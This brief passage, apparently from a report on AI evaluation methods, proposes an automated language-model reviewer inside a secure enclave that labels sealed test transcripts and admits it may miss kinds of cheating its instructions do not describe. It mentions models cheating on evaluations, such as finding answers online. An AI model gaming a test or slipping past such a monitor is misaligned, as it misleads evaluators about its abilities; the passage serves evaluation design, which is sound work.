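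An automatic reviewer inside the enclave could search the sealed transcripts for rarer problems. Kirgis and colleagues similarly used language models to find possible faults in τ-Bench, then checked them by hand. The reviewer would release only short labels, such as "refused" or "found the answer online", and the evaluator could check its labels against the 30 transcripts that people had read. But it would probably miss some kinds of cheating that its instructions didn't describe.
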